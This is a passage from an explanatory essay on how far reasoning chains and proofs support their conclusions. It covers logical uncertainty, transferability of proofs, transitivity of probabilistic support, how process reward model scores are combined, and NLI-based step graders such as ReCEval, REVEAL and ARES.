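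$$P(\text{prime} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{0.111}{4/15} \approx 0.42$$

The starting figure is only rough. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, points out that knowing as little as a number's last digit moves us away from it. Trying 7 as a divisor also fails, which raises the probability to 0.49. Then the reader notices that 8051 is 49 less than 8100:

$$8051 = 90^2 - 7^2 = (90 - 7)(90 + 7) = 83 \times 97$$

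When a reader sees the line 8051 = 83 × 97, the probability they assign to 8051 being prime drops to zero. The reader hasn't observed anything new about the outside world. The equation already followed from arithmetic they knew, but they hadn't worked it out. The line would not change the probability for someone who had already memorized the factors.

### Probabilities that change with thought

One repair is to let probabilities change as a person thinks. The statistician I. J. Good in 1950 and the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967 each proposed a weaker form of coherence (obedience to the axioms of probability) for limited reasoners. On Hacking's proposal, a person has to give a logical truth probability 1 only once they know it is a logical truth. They can therefore give "8051 is prime" a probability of 0.42 until they find the factors. But as Garrabrant and colleagues object, relaxing the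 rule doesn't settle which probabilities to hold before someone has a proof. The relaxed rule alone gives no reason to prefer 0.42 to 0.99.

Garber finds further faults in a model of this kind, which he calls evolving probability. In this model, a person who learns that a hypothesis h entails some evidence e makes e certain given h, then restores coherence as well as they can. Suppose h has a probability of 0.5, and "h and e" has a probability of 0.3. Once we learn that h entails e, the two must be equally probable. We could lower h to 0.3, raise "h and e" to 0.5, or move both to 0.6. The model allows all three, so we can't use it to determine whether the discovery supports h.

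The evolving probability model also fails on the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein argued in 1915 that his theory of gravity explained it. Scientists count this as support for the theory. But known evidence already has probability 1, so it cannot raise the probability of anything else. Garber argues that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered a logical relation between the theory and the anomaly. The model can't represent this, because it already treats the anomaly as certain given the theory and so has nothing to adjust.

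### Treating an entailment as something to learn

Garber proposes treating "A entails B" as a sentence that a person can be unsure of and then learn. We choose a small language containing the hypotheses, possible evidence and entailments relevant to the problem. We treat each of these as an atom, a sentence with no inner structure. A possible state of the world is any assignment of true or false to the atoms, even one that a logician would know to be impossible. Coherence then requires certainty only about sentences that are true under every assignment, such as "X or not X".

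The atoms need some connection to what they mean, so Garber adds a condition based on the rule that A and "A entails B" together give B. With $A \vdash B$ for "A entails B", the condition is

$$P(A \wedge B \wedge (A \vdash B)) = P(A \wedge (A \vdash B))$$

He proves that a reasoner can satisfy it and still be unsure of every entailment sentence in the language, except those in which a tautology entails a contradiction.

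This makes the standard measures usable again. Let A be the rules of arithmetic, which the reader accepts with certainty, and let B be "8051 is not prime", which has probability 0.58 after the checks for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5. Learning that A entails B raises the probability of B to 1. D is then 0.42, Z is 1 and L is infinite, as they should be for a conclusive argument.

Several philosophers doubt that the repair is sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van Fraassen questioned whether probabilities for logical facts would behave properly under this scheme. Garber admits that his condition does not guarantee that the sign "⊢" stands for a kind of entailment. Adding more of entailment's rules would bring the sign closer to entailment, but with each added rule the reasoner must know more logic from the start.

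Easwaran observes that the small language still requires some logical omniscience, because a reasoner must recognize every tautology, however long. He also considers Haim Gaifman's alternative, which assigns probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, such as those short enough for the person to grasp. Omniscience then extends only to deductions that stay inside that set. But a very long proof may consist entirely of short sentences, and a mathematician can reasonably be unsure of its conclusion. Similarly, every line of a long reasoning chain is often easy to read even though the result is far from obvious.

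Another complaint is that Mercury's orbit was supposed to support Einstein's theory, but on Garber's account the support comes from a fact about logic. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style*, argues that no approach of this type can solve the problem of old evidence. Later versions allow the theory to explain the evidence without entailing it, and *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that they are either unsound or under-motivated. These criticisms matter less for mathematical proofs, where the reader wants to learn about the logical relation itself.

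Garber's model is also weak as an account of reasoning chains because it treats the entailment as a single atom and leaves out how the reader came to accept it. Someone who multiplied 83 by 97 and someone who heard from a friend that 8051 is not prime could both learn the same atom, although only the first has seen a proof.

### Prices that no quick strategy can beat

Logical induction, a method from Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a standard for the probabilities a reasoner assigns before a proof is available. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 42 cents for "8051 is prime" represents a probability of 0.42. Every day the reasoner posts new prices, and a slow deductive process adds proved theorems to a public list.

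Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. Each trader is a strategy that takes the day number and the price history and returns a set of orders. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day and wait for the theorem to appear on the list. From then on every share would pay $1, so the trader's profits would grow without limit from a limited risk. More precisely, a trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, under all truth assignments consistent with the theorems listed so far, are bounded below but not above as the days go on.

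A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Ordinary coherence has a similar justification, that nobody should be able to construct a set of bets the reasoner is bound to lose. But anyone who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know can construct such bets, so only a logically omniscient reasoner can avoid them all. The logical induction criterion protects the reasoner only from strategies that someone could compute quickly.

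The main theorem is that for any deductive process, a program exists whose prices meet the criterion. The program combines the traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader makes no trades. Orders must change smoothly as prices change to guarantee that such prices exist. Otherwise a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since a trader would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

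Prices that meet the criterion converge over time, and their limits satisfy the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0. Prices also become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. The claim that it outputs one of these numbers on input n can be proved by running the program, though the proof may arrive long after day n. The claim's price on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price on day n of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

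These guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical because it wastes resources, has no method for selecting which questions to work on, and may converge very slowly. They also show that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. A market could therefore price "8051 is prime" at 99 cents today and still meet it. The criterion explains how a bounded reasoner's probabilities can be orderly as a whole, but it doesn't determine how much one proof should change one reader's mind.

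### Estimates that an argument can overturn

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, make the argument itself an input. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "no verdict". Their heuristic estimator takes a statement $\varphi$ and a set of arguments, and always returns a best guess:

$$\tilde{P}(\varphi, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n) \in [0, 1]$$

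With no arguments, the estimate is a default guess. The arguments about whether 8051 is prime could be the frequency of primes, the divisibility checks and the factorization. Adding them in that order would move the estimated probability that it is prime to 0.11, then 0.42, then 0.

Christiano and colleagues study arguments that use a presumption of independence. If we know how likely two things are but nothing about how they are related, we multiply their probabilities to estimate the chance of both. They apply this to twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. If x and x + 2 each have a 1/ln N chance of being prime, the chance that both are is about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. This number grows without limit as N grows. If we also presume that different pairs are independent, we get a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin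 primes.

The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The argument relied on a reasonable default assumption, which this further fact defeats. For twin primes, the corrections are milder. For instance, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

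An estimate of this kind accounts for chance but not for connections we may have overlooked, so even a conclusion with a final probability of 1 could still be overturned. For example, in a small circuit of logic gates with three random inputs, the presumption of independence gives a probability of 30/64 that the output is 1. The true probability is 2/8, because two of the gates share an input.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good estimator should have. Two require it to treat constants and sums as expected values do. It should also respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, give the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments, and presume independence where nothing suggests a connection. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator should not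 be able to predict its own errors. If we could foresee that further arguments would on average raise an estimate, the estimate should already have been higher.

They do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the new estimate is further from the truth than the old one. Learning that 7 does not divide 8051 misled us in the same way, by raising the probability of "prime" to 0.49. A valid argument can support a false conclusion for someone with incomplete information. Someone who searches for valid but misleading arguments will usually find some, so it matters to a reader how an author chose which arguments to present.

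Heuristic estimators are still mostly a specification, but they come closer than logical induction to describing what a reader does with a proof. According to Christiano and colleagues, existing systems for assigning probabilities to logical statements would not raise the probability that there are infinitely many twin primes when given the argument above. Such arguments would affect the systems' probabilities only after they had made good predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. After Hardy has verified enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, he starts to believe new ones before he can prove them.

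### What the text shows and who wrote it

Hardy's trust is based on the author's record, and he could have it without following a single line of the argument. A reader can therefore get two kinds of evidence from a proof, one from its content and one from the fact that a reliable person wrote it. Suppose a friend who is right about such questions 95% of the time tells us that 8051 is not prime. The probability that it is not prime rises from 0.58 to 0.96, and it would rise just as far if the friend's reasons were illegible. If the friend also writes "83 × 97", we can do the multiplication, and after that the friend's record no longer matters. If the friend had written "83 × 93", the product would be 7,719 and the content would not support the claim, though we might still put some trust in the friend's word.

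Easwaran uses this difference to explain which proofs mathematicians accept. Don Fallis had argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs, since they accept long, incomplete and computer-assisted proofs that are probably less reliable. Easwaran replies that the accepted proofs are transferable. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion by considering its steps, without relying on the author's word.

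The Miller–Rabin test for primes gives an example of non-transferable evidence. To test a number p, the author picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. A prime p passes every time, but a non-prime p fails for at least three quarters of the smaller numbers. The chance that a non-prime passes ten independent trials is therefore at most 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. For the author, ten passes give "p is prime" a score of at least 6 on L (in base-10 logarithms).

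A reader who sees only the published calculations can check them all and still have little reason to believe the conclusion. If a number isn't prime, up to a quarter of the smaller numbers may fail to reveal this, and the author could have listed only those. The evidence depends on the numbers having been chosen at random, which the list can't show. Readers could rerun the test with their own random numbers, but Easwaran counts this as reproducing the evidence, as in an experiment, not as receiving the author's proof.

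Transferable proofs may leave gaps, as long as a relevant expert can fill them without constructing much independently. They may also be too long for one person to follow. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a family of algebraic structures, was about 10,000 pages long, and no one had followed all of it when Easwaran wrote. Every reader had to take parts on trust, but no single step had to be trusted by everyone. Easwaran considers computer proofs a borderline case because readers can inspect and rerun the program but do not go through all the steps themselves.

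Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that parts of this definition are unsuitable and that randomized arguments are also transferable under any suitable definition. Fallis replies in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability does not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. Easwaran leaves open whether mathematicians ought to insist on transferability. None of this undermines the distinction that matters for a reasoning chain, between evidence from its content and evidence from its authorship. If a model is usually right, we have a reason to believe its answers, but that reason is the same whether the model derives an answer or merely asserts it, so inferential warrant has to come from the content.

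### Support depends on the reader

What a reader can get from the content depends on what that reader can do. The line "8051 = 90² − 7², so it is not prime" is enough for someone who knows how to factor a difference of two squares. Someone who can multiply but has forgotten that rule needs to see "83 × 97". A child who can't yet multiply has only the author's word in either case. (Usable information, a measure from machine learning, depends on the reader in a similar way.)

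Support is still a matter of fact. The product of 83 and 97 is 8,051 for everyone, and whether a step is valid doesn't depend on who reads it. Given a reader's knowledge and abilities, the text either enables them to verify the conclusion or doesn't, and they can be wrong about which. Easwaran requires the gaps in a proof to be valid as well as convincing. He suggests that in the early nineteenth century whole communities of mathematicians may have accepted faulty reasoning in analysis, the theory behind calculus. If so, those proofs persuaded them without supporting the conclusions.

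How much support a proof gives depends on the reader's abilities. A set theorist may accept "by a straightforward application of the Axiom of Choice" where a number theorist would want the details. A score for support therefore needs a specified reader, such as someone who knows school algebra and has seen only the question. The more a reader can work out alone, the less a chain has to contribute, and for an omniscient reader it contributes nothing. A grader that can factor 8051 at a glance might approve the step "8051 is not prime" without noticing that the chain never gave a factor.

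## Does support pass along a chain of steps?

Entailment is transitive, which means that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. This is why a reader can check a proof one step at a time. Weaker kinds of support are not always transitive. Roche, in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, gives the example of a card picked at random from a standard pack. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1. Learning only that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But a heart cannot be a diamond, so the first claim in the chain rules out the last.

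The second link, from "red" to "diamond", is fine for someone who knows only that the card is red. But anyone who has read the chain also knows that the card is a heart, which is a defeater for that step. A grader that judges each step only against the one before it never compares "diamond" with "heart", so it passes both links. Support can also fail to carry through in less artificial cases. Roche and Shogenji note in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* that academic philosophers are more likely than other people to have a doctorate, and that people with doctorates are more likely to be well paid. Even together, these facts don't imply that academic philosophers are more likely to be well paid.

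Deductive steps are safe from this problem because extra information cannot undo an entailment. For any other step, a grader has to take into account everything earlier in the chain that bears on it. (ARES, a grader that checks each step against the earlier ones it has found sound, goes some way towards this.)

The card example concerns relevance, but firmness can also fail to pass along a chain. Suppose the evidence gives B a probability of 0.9. C has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.1 if B is false, whatever the evidence. The probability of C given the evidence is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Someone who accepts claims with a probability above 0.85 would accept B on the evidence, and would accept C if certain of B, but should not accept C on the evidence. Roche and Shogenji prove that such cases exist for every threshold from one half upwards.

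### Screening off

Now suppose that Smith looks at the card and reports that it is red. Smith says "red" for 90% of red cards and for 10% of black ones. The report makes it more likely that the card is red, and a red card is more likely to be a heart. This time support passes along the chain, because the report raises the probability of a heart from 0.25 to 0.45. Smith's report bears on the suit only through the colour, so once we know the colour, the report doesn't change the probability of a heart.

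Tomoji Shogenji made this into a general condition in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003). B screens off A from C if

$$P(C \mid A \wedge B) = P(C \mid B) \quad \text{and} \quad P(C \mid A \wedge \neg B) = P(C \mid \neg B)$$

If A supports B, B supports C, and B screens off A from C, then A supports C. In the chain about the heart and the diamond, B does not screen off A from C, because a red card has a 1/2 chance of being a diamond, but a red card that is also a heart has no chance of being one.

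Roche shows that the condition can be weaker. Support still passes if, once we know whether B is true, learning A either raises the probability of C or leaves it unchanged. Suppose your daughter Sally, who is reliable, tells you that the neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. Her report supports "it is a sports car" because it makes it likely that the car is a Ferrari, and also because, if she is wrong, the car probably looks like a Ferrari and so is probably some other sports car. The weaker condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Roche gives a case in which support passes without it.

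Screening off also lets us calculate how much support gets through. Let the effect of A on B be the difference between the probability of B if A is true and its probability if A is false. (The example of Ellen the Baptist used the same comparison.) If B screens off A from C, the law of total probability gives

$$P(C \mid A) = P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A) + P(C \mid \neg B)\,P(\neg B \mid A)$$

The same equation holds with ¬A in place of A. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and using the fact that the probabilities of B and ¬B add up to 1, we get

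$$P(C \mid A) - P(C \mid \neg A) = [P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \neg A)] \times [P(C \mid B) - P(C \mid \neg B)]$$

So the effect of the chain is the product of the effects of its links. Smith's report has an effect of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on "red", and "red" has an effect of 0.5 on "heart", so the report has an effect of 0.4 on "heart". The formula isn't valid for the first chain, where it gives an effect of 1/3 for "heart" on "diamond" but the true effect is −1/3.

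The formula also explains why, as *Transitivity and partial screening off* reports, evidence against a claim does not pass along a chain under this condition. If A makes B less likely and B makes C less likely, the two negative effects multiply to give a positive one, so A makes C more likely.

In a longer chain, the formula holds if each step screens off everything before it from the next step. The effect then cannot grow, since no link has an effect greater than 1. If each link has an effect of 0.8, the overall effect is 0.64 after two links, about 0.33 after five, and about 0.11 after ten.

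Few written reasoning chains have this simple linear form. In the ticket derivation, "3c = 60" relies on both the earlier line about 2c adult tickets and the total of 60, which comes directly from the question. The line about adult tickets therefore does not screen off the question from the rest of the chain, and a grader given only that line could not determine whether "3c = 60" follows.

### How much does the first premise matter?

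An effect of 0.11 after ten links may suggest that the conclusion of a long chain must be improbable. The philosopher C. I. Lewis drew a similar conclusion in 1929. He argued that if every probable claim rested on another that was only probable, without end, the probability of the original claim would be the product of infinitely many numbers below 1, which he took to be zero. He therefore held that some claims must be certain. Hans Reichenbach disagreed, and the two argued about it for more than twenty years.

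Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, side with Reichenbach. They point out that Lewis left out a term when he calculated the probability of a claim as the probability of its reason times the probability of the claim given that reason. The claim could also be true if the reason is false, so the law of total probability adds a second product for that possibility.

In a chain where each step has a probability of 0.99 if the previous one is true and 0.19 if it is false, the effect per link is again 0.8. After ten links, the conclusion has a probability of 0.955 if the first premise is true and 0.848 if it is false. After a hundred links, Lewis's product would be at most 0.37, but the conclusion's probability is 0.95 whether or not the first premise is true.

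Atkinson and Peijnenburg use the term "fading foundations" for the way a chain's first premise matters less to the conclusion as the chain gets longer. In the example, the conclusion is firm because of what we assumed about the links, and the first premise adds almost nothing. Checking that premise would therefore tell us little about whether to believe the conclusion. It would be more useful to ask where the figures of 0.99 and 0.19 came from.

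The exceptions are chains whose links come very close to entailment, as in many mathematical solutions. For example, if 3c = 60, then c = 20, and if 3c is not 60, then c is not 20. The effect of that link is 1, and a chain of such links passes on the full weight of its first premise however long it is. Misreading 60 tickets as 90 at the start would make the answer just as wrong after fifty lines of algebra as after one. So the groundedness of the first premise matters much more in a calculation than in a long chain of loosely connected considerations.

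### Combining the scores of steps

A process reward model scores each step separately, so anyone who uses one to compare whole solutions has to combine the scores. Suppose each score is the probability that a step is right, and a chain has ten steps that each score 0.95.

We could multiply the scores, which gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. This is the probability that all ten steps are right if errors in different steps are independent. It is also correct without independence if each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are.

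The philosopher John Pollock held that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, so we take the minimum, which is 0.95. His rule was about degrees of justification, which he did not think behaved like probabilities. If we read the minimum as the probability that every step is right, it is the highest possible value, and it is correct only if the weakest step is wrong whenever any other step is.

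Ernest Adams proved a bound that does not depend on how errors are related. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is. If we treat "this step is right" as a premise for each of the ten steps, each with probability 0.95, the uncertainties add up to 0.5, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.50. With twenty such steps, the bound falls to zero and no longer constrains the conclusion's probability.

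An argument's conclusion can be false even when each of its premises is highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) describes an argument about a lottery with many tickets. Each premise is that a particular ticket won't win, and the conclusion is that none of them will. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, exactly one wins, and the argument covers them all. Each premise then has a probability of 0.999, but the conclusion is certainly false.

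| Rule | Ten steps at 0.95 | 1,000 lottery premises | Gives the probability that every step is right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.37 | errors are independent |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.999 | errors overlap completely |
| Adams's bound | at least 0.50 | at least 0 | no two errors ever occur together |

Adams's bound is exact for the lottery because no two of the premises can be false together. A model's reasoning errors probably tend to occur together, because a model that misunderstands the question is likely to get several steps wrong. That would put the probability that all its steps are right between the product of the steps' individual probabilities and the smallest of them. The probability that its answer is right could be higher than any of these figures, since a wrong step doesn't always make the answer wrong.

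The choice of rule can change which solution a grader prefers. A chain of two steps at 0.8 has a product of 0.64, so it scores higher than the ten-step chain on the product but lower on the minimum. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that people who use PRMs to pick the best of several solutions typically take the product if the scores are probabilities and the minimum otherwise. In their own experiments, they multiplied the scores of PRMs trained to classify steps as right or wrong, such as Math-Shepherd, and took the minimum for others, such as OmegaPRM and ImplicitPRM.

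Some training methods add or average the scores instead, which spreads the credit for an answer evenly over all its steps. But an average is a poor measure of how well the steps support the conclusion. If nine steps score 1 and one essential step scores 0, the average is 0.9, even though the chain does not support its conclusion.

### Training a grader on the weakest link

In June 2026, Jia and colleagues published a method that also uses the weakest-link idea to train a PRM. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so they wanted the PRM to learn which steps were wrong using only the correctness of each final answer. They assumed that a solution is correct if and only if every step in it is.

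Jia and colleagues' PRM reads a solution from the beginning and, after each step, gives a probability that there has been an error so far. On the weakest-link assumption, the probability of an error in the whole solution should be the highest of these numbers. But when they trained a model to make this maximum match the correctness of the answers, it soon gave probabilities near zero for every step until the last, where they rose sharply. By the last step the model has read the whole solution, so it can predict whether the answer is right without learning anything about the earlier steps.

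Jia and colleagues then replaced the maximum with a weighted average of the error probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_T$, in which higher probabilities get more weight:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p_1 e^{p_1/\alpha} + \cdots + p_T e^{p_T/\alpha}}{e^{p_1/\alpha} + \cdots + e^{p_T/\alpha}}$$

The number α controls how much more weight steps with higher values get. As α approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum, and as α grows, it approaches the plain average. Every step keeps some weight, so training also encourages the model to get the early ones right.

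One of their test cases asks for the least possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The third step of the solution picks 7, 2, 2 and 3, which is invalid because 2 appears twice, and the solution then adds them to get 14. The PRM, which was trained only on whether answers were correct, gave error probabilities of 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94 after the four steps, rising sharply at the step with the mistake. With α = 1, the setting in the main experiments, these combine to 0.65, compared with a maximum of 0.94 and an average of 0.50. The answer of 14 happens to be correct despite the invalid step, because 3, 4 and 7 are distinct, multiply to 84 and add up to 14.

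Support does not reliably pass along a chain of steps. Jia and colleagues tested their process reward models (PRMs) on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first error. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. A PRM built on a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best rival trained on the same kind of information. On the hardest problems, the new PRM accepted 84.6% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 11.3% of the faulty ones.

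The method does much better when the training labels record whether a solution contains an error, rather than whether its answer is right. Jia and colleagues derived such labels from human annotations and used them to train a PRM built on a different model. It scored 64.3, close to a PRM trained on the annotations for every step. To imitate right answers reached by wrong steps, they then replaced 20% of the error-free solutions with faulty ones still labelled correct, and the score fell only to 62.0. But 20% may be too mild a test, because some of the studies discussed earlier found flawed reasoning behind about half of a model's correct answers.

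The assumption that one wrong step spoils a solution is also too strict for judging warrant. Of the 24 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues found to have a correct answer and an error, 22 still supported the answer. Jia and colleagues suggest drawing a solution as a graph, with arrows from each claim to the claims derived from it, and removing any claims that the model later retracts. That would remove the eight errors that the physics models abandoned or repaired, but not the seven in side remarks, which were never retracted and which no other step depended on.

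The way Jia and colleagues combine the PRM's scores when choosing among solutions also doesn't match what the scores measure. Each score covers the whole solution so far, so an error in the third step also counts against the fourth. In the example about 84, the last score alone gives a probability of 0.06 that the solution is free of errors, while multiplying all four gives less than 0.01. If the scores were perfectly consistent, the last would be the lowest and would already cover every step, so taking the minimum would be the right rule.

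### Valid steps that give no new warrant

All these rules concern the quality of a chain's steps, but a chain with perfect steps and true premises can still fail to give anyone a new reason to believe its conclusion. In the simplest case, the conclusion is also a premise, as in the bare assertion about the tickets. The philosopher Crispin Wright drew attention to subtler cases, in which the evidence for a premise is good only if we already have reason to believe the conclusion.

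The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two arguments that Wright compares. In the first, we learn that Jones has eaten a large risotto of poisonous toadstools. We infer that he has absorbed a lethal dose, and from this that he will soon die. Justification transmits from the second step to the conclusion, meaning that we are justified in believing he will soon die because we are justified in believing he has absorbed a lethal dose.

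The second argument is about Jessica and Jocelyn, whom we know to be indistinguishable twins. We reason that a girl looks just like Jessica, so she is Jessica, so she is not Jocelyn. The last step is valid, but the girl's looks are a reason to think she is Jessica only if we already have some other reason to think she is not Jocelyn. This is a transmission failure, because we are entitled to the premise that she is Jessica only if we have that other reason, and the argument then adds nothing to it.

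If we had read the girl's name in her passport, the inference from "she is Jessica" to "she is not Jocelyn" would give us a good reason to believe that she is not Jocelyn. So the inference itself is not at fault. Whether a step gives new warrant can depend on evidence that the step doesn't mention.

Some transmission failures are visible in the probabilities. A visitor to a zoo sees an animal that looks like a zebra, infers that it is a zebra, and infers from that that it is not a mule in disguise. Suppose the visitor's probabilities before looking were 0.50 for a zebra, 0.01 for a disguised mule, and 0.49 for an animal that does not look like a zebra. Seeing the animal rules out the last possibility, which raises the probability of a zebra to 0.98. But the probability that the animal is not a disguised mule falls from 0.99 to 0.98, because a disguised mule would look the same. Roche and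 Shogenji treat the case as another failure of transitivity. The animal's look supports "zebra", and "zebra" entails "not a disguised mule", but the look counts slightly against "not a disguised mule". That conclusion is still highly probable after the visitor looks, so a grader that measured only this final probability would miss the problem.

The most disputed case is a proof by the philosopher G. E. Moore that there is a material world. The proof starts from my experience of a hand in front of my face, concludes that here is a hand, and then concludes that there is a material world. On Wright's analysis, the experience is a reason to believe in the hand only for someone who already has reason to believe in a material world, so the proof fails in the same way as the argument about the twins.

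The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Transmission of Justification and Warrant* interprets James Pryor as holding that an experience of a hand can by itself give someone a provisional justification for believing that there is a hand, without any prior assumption about the material world. The premise then doesn't rest on the conclusion that there is a material world, so its justification can transmit to that conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, some defenders of this proof say it seems feeble because it can justify its conclusion but cannot resolve doubt. Someone who already doubts that there is a material world will not trust the experience, so the proof gives them no reason to accept its conclusion.

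Roche and Shogenji partly agree with each side. They argue that the experience raises the probability of a material world. Without one, it would take a deception aimed at producing this very experience, while in a material world many ordinary things could cause it even if no hand were there. But they suspect that the experience makes "here is a hand" firm enough to believe only if "there is a material world" is firm enough already. If so, the proof adds some support but never makes an unacceptable conclusion acceptable.

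The ticket problem gives a plainer example that doesn't depend on who is right about Moore. Suppose the derivation went on: "So there were 20 child tickets and 40 adult tickets. That makes 60, so the shop sold no senior tickets." The new step is valid, but the derivation had already assumed that there were no senior tickets, so the model could have written the same lines if the shop had sold some. The sum confirms the algebra but gives no reason to rule out senior tickets. If the figures of 20 and 40 had come from the shop's till, the same step would have shown that the shop sold no senior tickets. The product and the minimum would give that step the full score in both cases, because neither has a term for where a premise came from.

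## Can support be checked by asking whether each step follows from earlier ones?

One way to score a reasoning step is to check whether it follows from earlier ones. Researchers first automated this check with natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The shop sold 60 tickets" entails "the shop sold some tickets", contradicts "the shop sold nothing", and is neutral towards "the shop sold 20 child tickets".

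### From contradictions to inferences

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes 18 scores for reasoning chains, two of which it classes as logical inference. One uses an NLI model to find the highest probability that any two steps contradict each other, and subtracts it from 1. The other does the same for a step and a sentence of the question. Neither uses the model's estimate of entailment, so they measure only whether a chain is free of contradictions. A list of unrelated truths would get full marks, and so would the bare assertion about the tickets, because neither contains a contradiction.

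*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) added a test of the inference itself. It splits each step into premises and a conclusion, and uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. This catches a step that argues from "the Moon is a moon" and "the Earth is a planet" to "the Moon and the Earth are planets". A second score measures whether the step contradicts the question or earlier conclusions, and a third measures how much the step helps to predict the answer. For each of the three, the chain's overall score is that of its worst step.

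The method worked well on errors that researchers had planted in correct chains. Its correlation with invented facts was 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the best ROSCOE score. On school mathematics solutions written by a language model, its correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was only 0.36. The method is also limited in what it checks. The entailment test covers only the premises a step repeats, and the search for contradictions compares a conclusion with one earlier statement at a time, although a step like "3c = 60" in the ticket derivation depends on two earlier statements together.

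Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built a dataset called REVEAL to test graders of this kind. It has 1,002 chains by three language models, answering 704 questions that mostly need outside knowledge. Annotators marked whether each step was relevant to the question. If a step introduced a fact, they marked whether a Wikipedia passage supported it. If it drew an inference, they marked whether the inference was valid, assuming all the facts were true. One chain puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is valid.

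The separate labels show where these models went wrong. Of the steps that drew an inference, 87.5% were logically correct, but Wikipedia passages fully supported only 43.8% of the steps that stated a fact. The second figure is low partly because the search for passages was poor. The researchers checked 40 unsupported steps by hand and found that 21 were true.

The graders had the opposite weakness. Jacovi and colleagues measured them by macro-F1, which averages a score for finding correct steps and a score for finding incorrect ones. Each score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of steps the grader labels as that kind that really are, and recall, the share of steps of that kind that the grader finds. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters had the best result on attribution, 88.4, and the worst on logic, 47.3. It was trained on pairs of simple factual claims, which did not prepare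 it to recognize a valid inference from several steps. The best general language model in the test, PaLM 2, scored 77.6 on logic.

Checking steps separately still improved scores. PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it gave one verdict on a whole chain and 76.4 when its verdicts on the individual steps were combined. GPT-3's score rose from 35.6 to 71.9. These models are several years old, but part of the difficulty lies in the task itself. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the chains because each had at least one step on which no three of the five annotators agreed.

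### Keeping only the claims that pass

REVEAL gives no logic label to a step that comes after a logically incorrect one. Such steps are common, because a model that makes a mistake usually goes on to reason from it. If a chain wrongly derives 5x = 9x − 20 and then concludes that x = 5, a grader that accepts every earlier step as a premise will approve the conclusion, because it follows from the incorrect equation.

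You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, designed a grader called ARES to catch these inherited errors. It works as follows:

1. Put the facts from the question into a set of premises. Each fact $i$ goes in with a probability $p_i$, which was 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. Have an entailment model score how well the premises support the first step. You and colleagues mostly use a language model for this.
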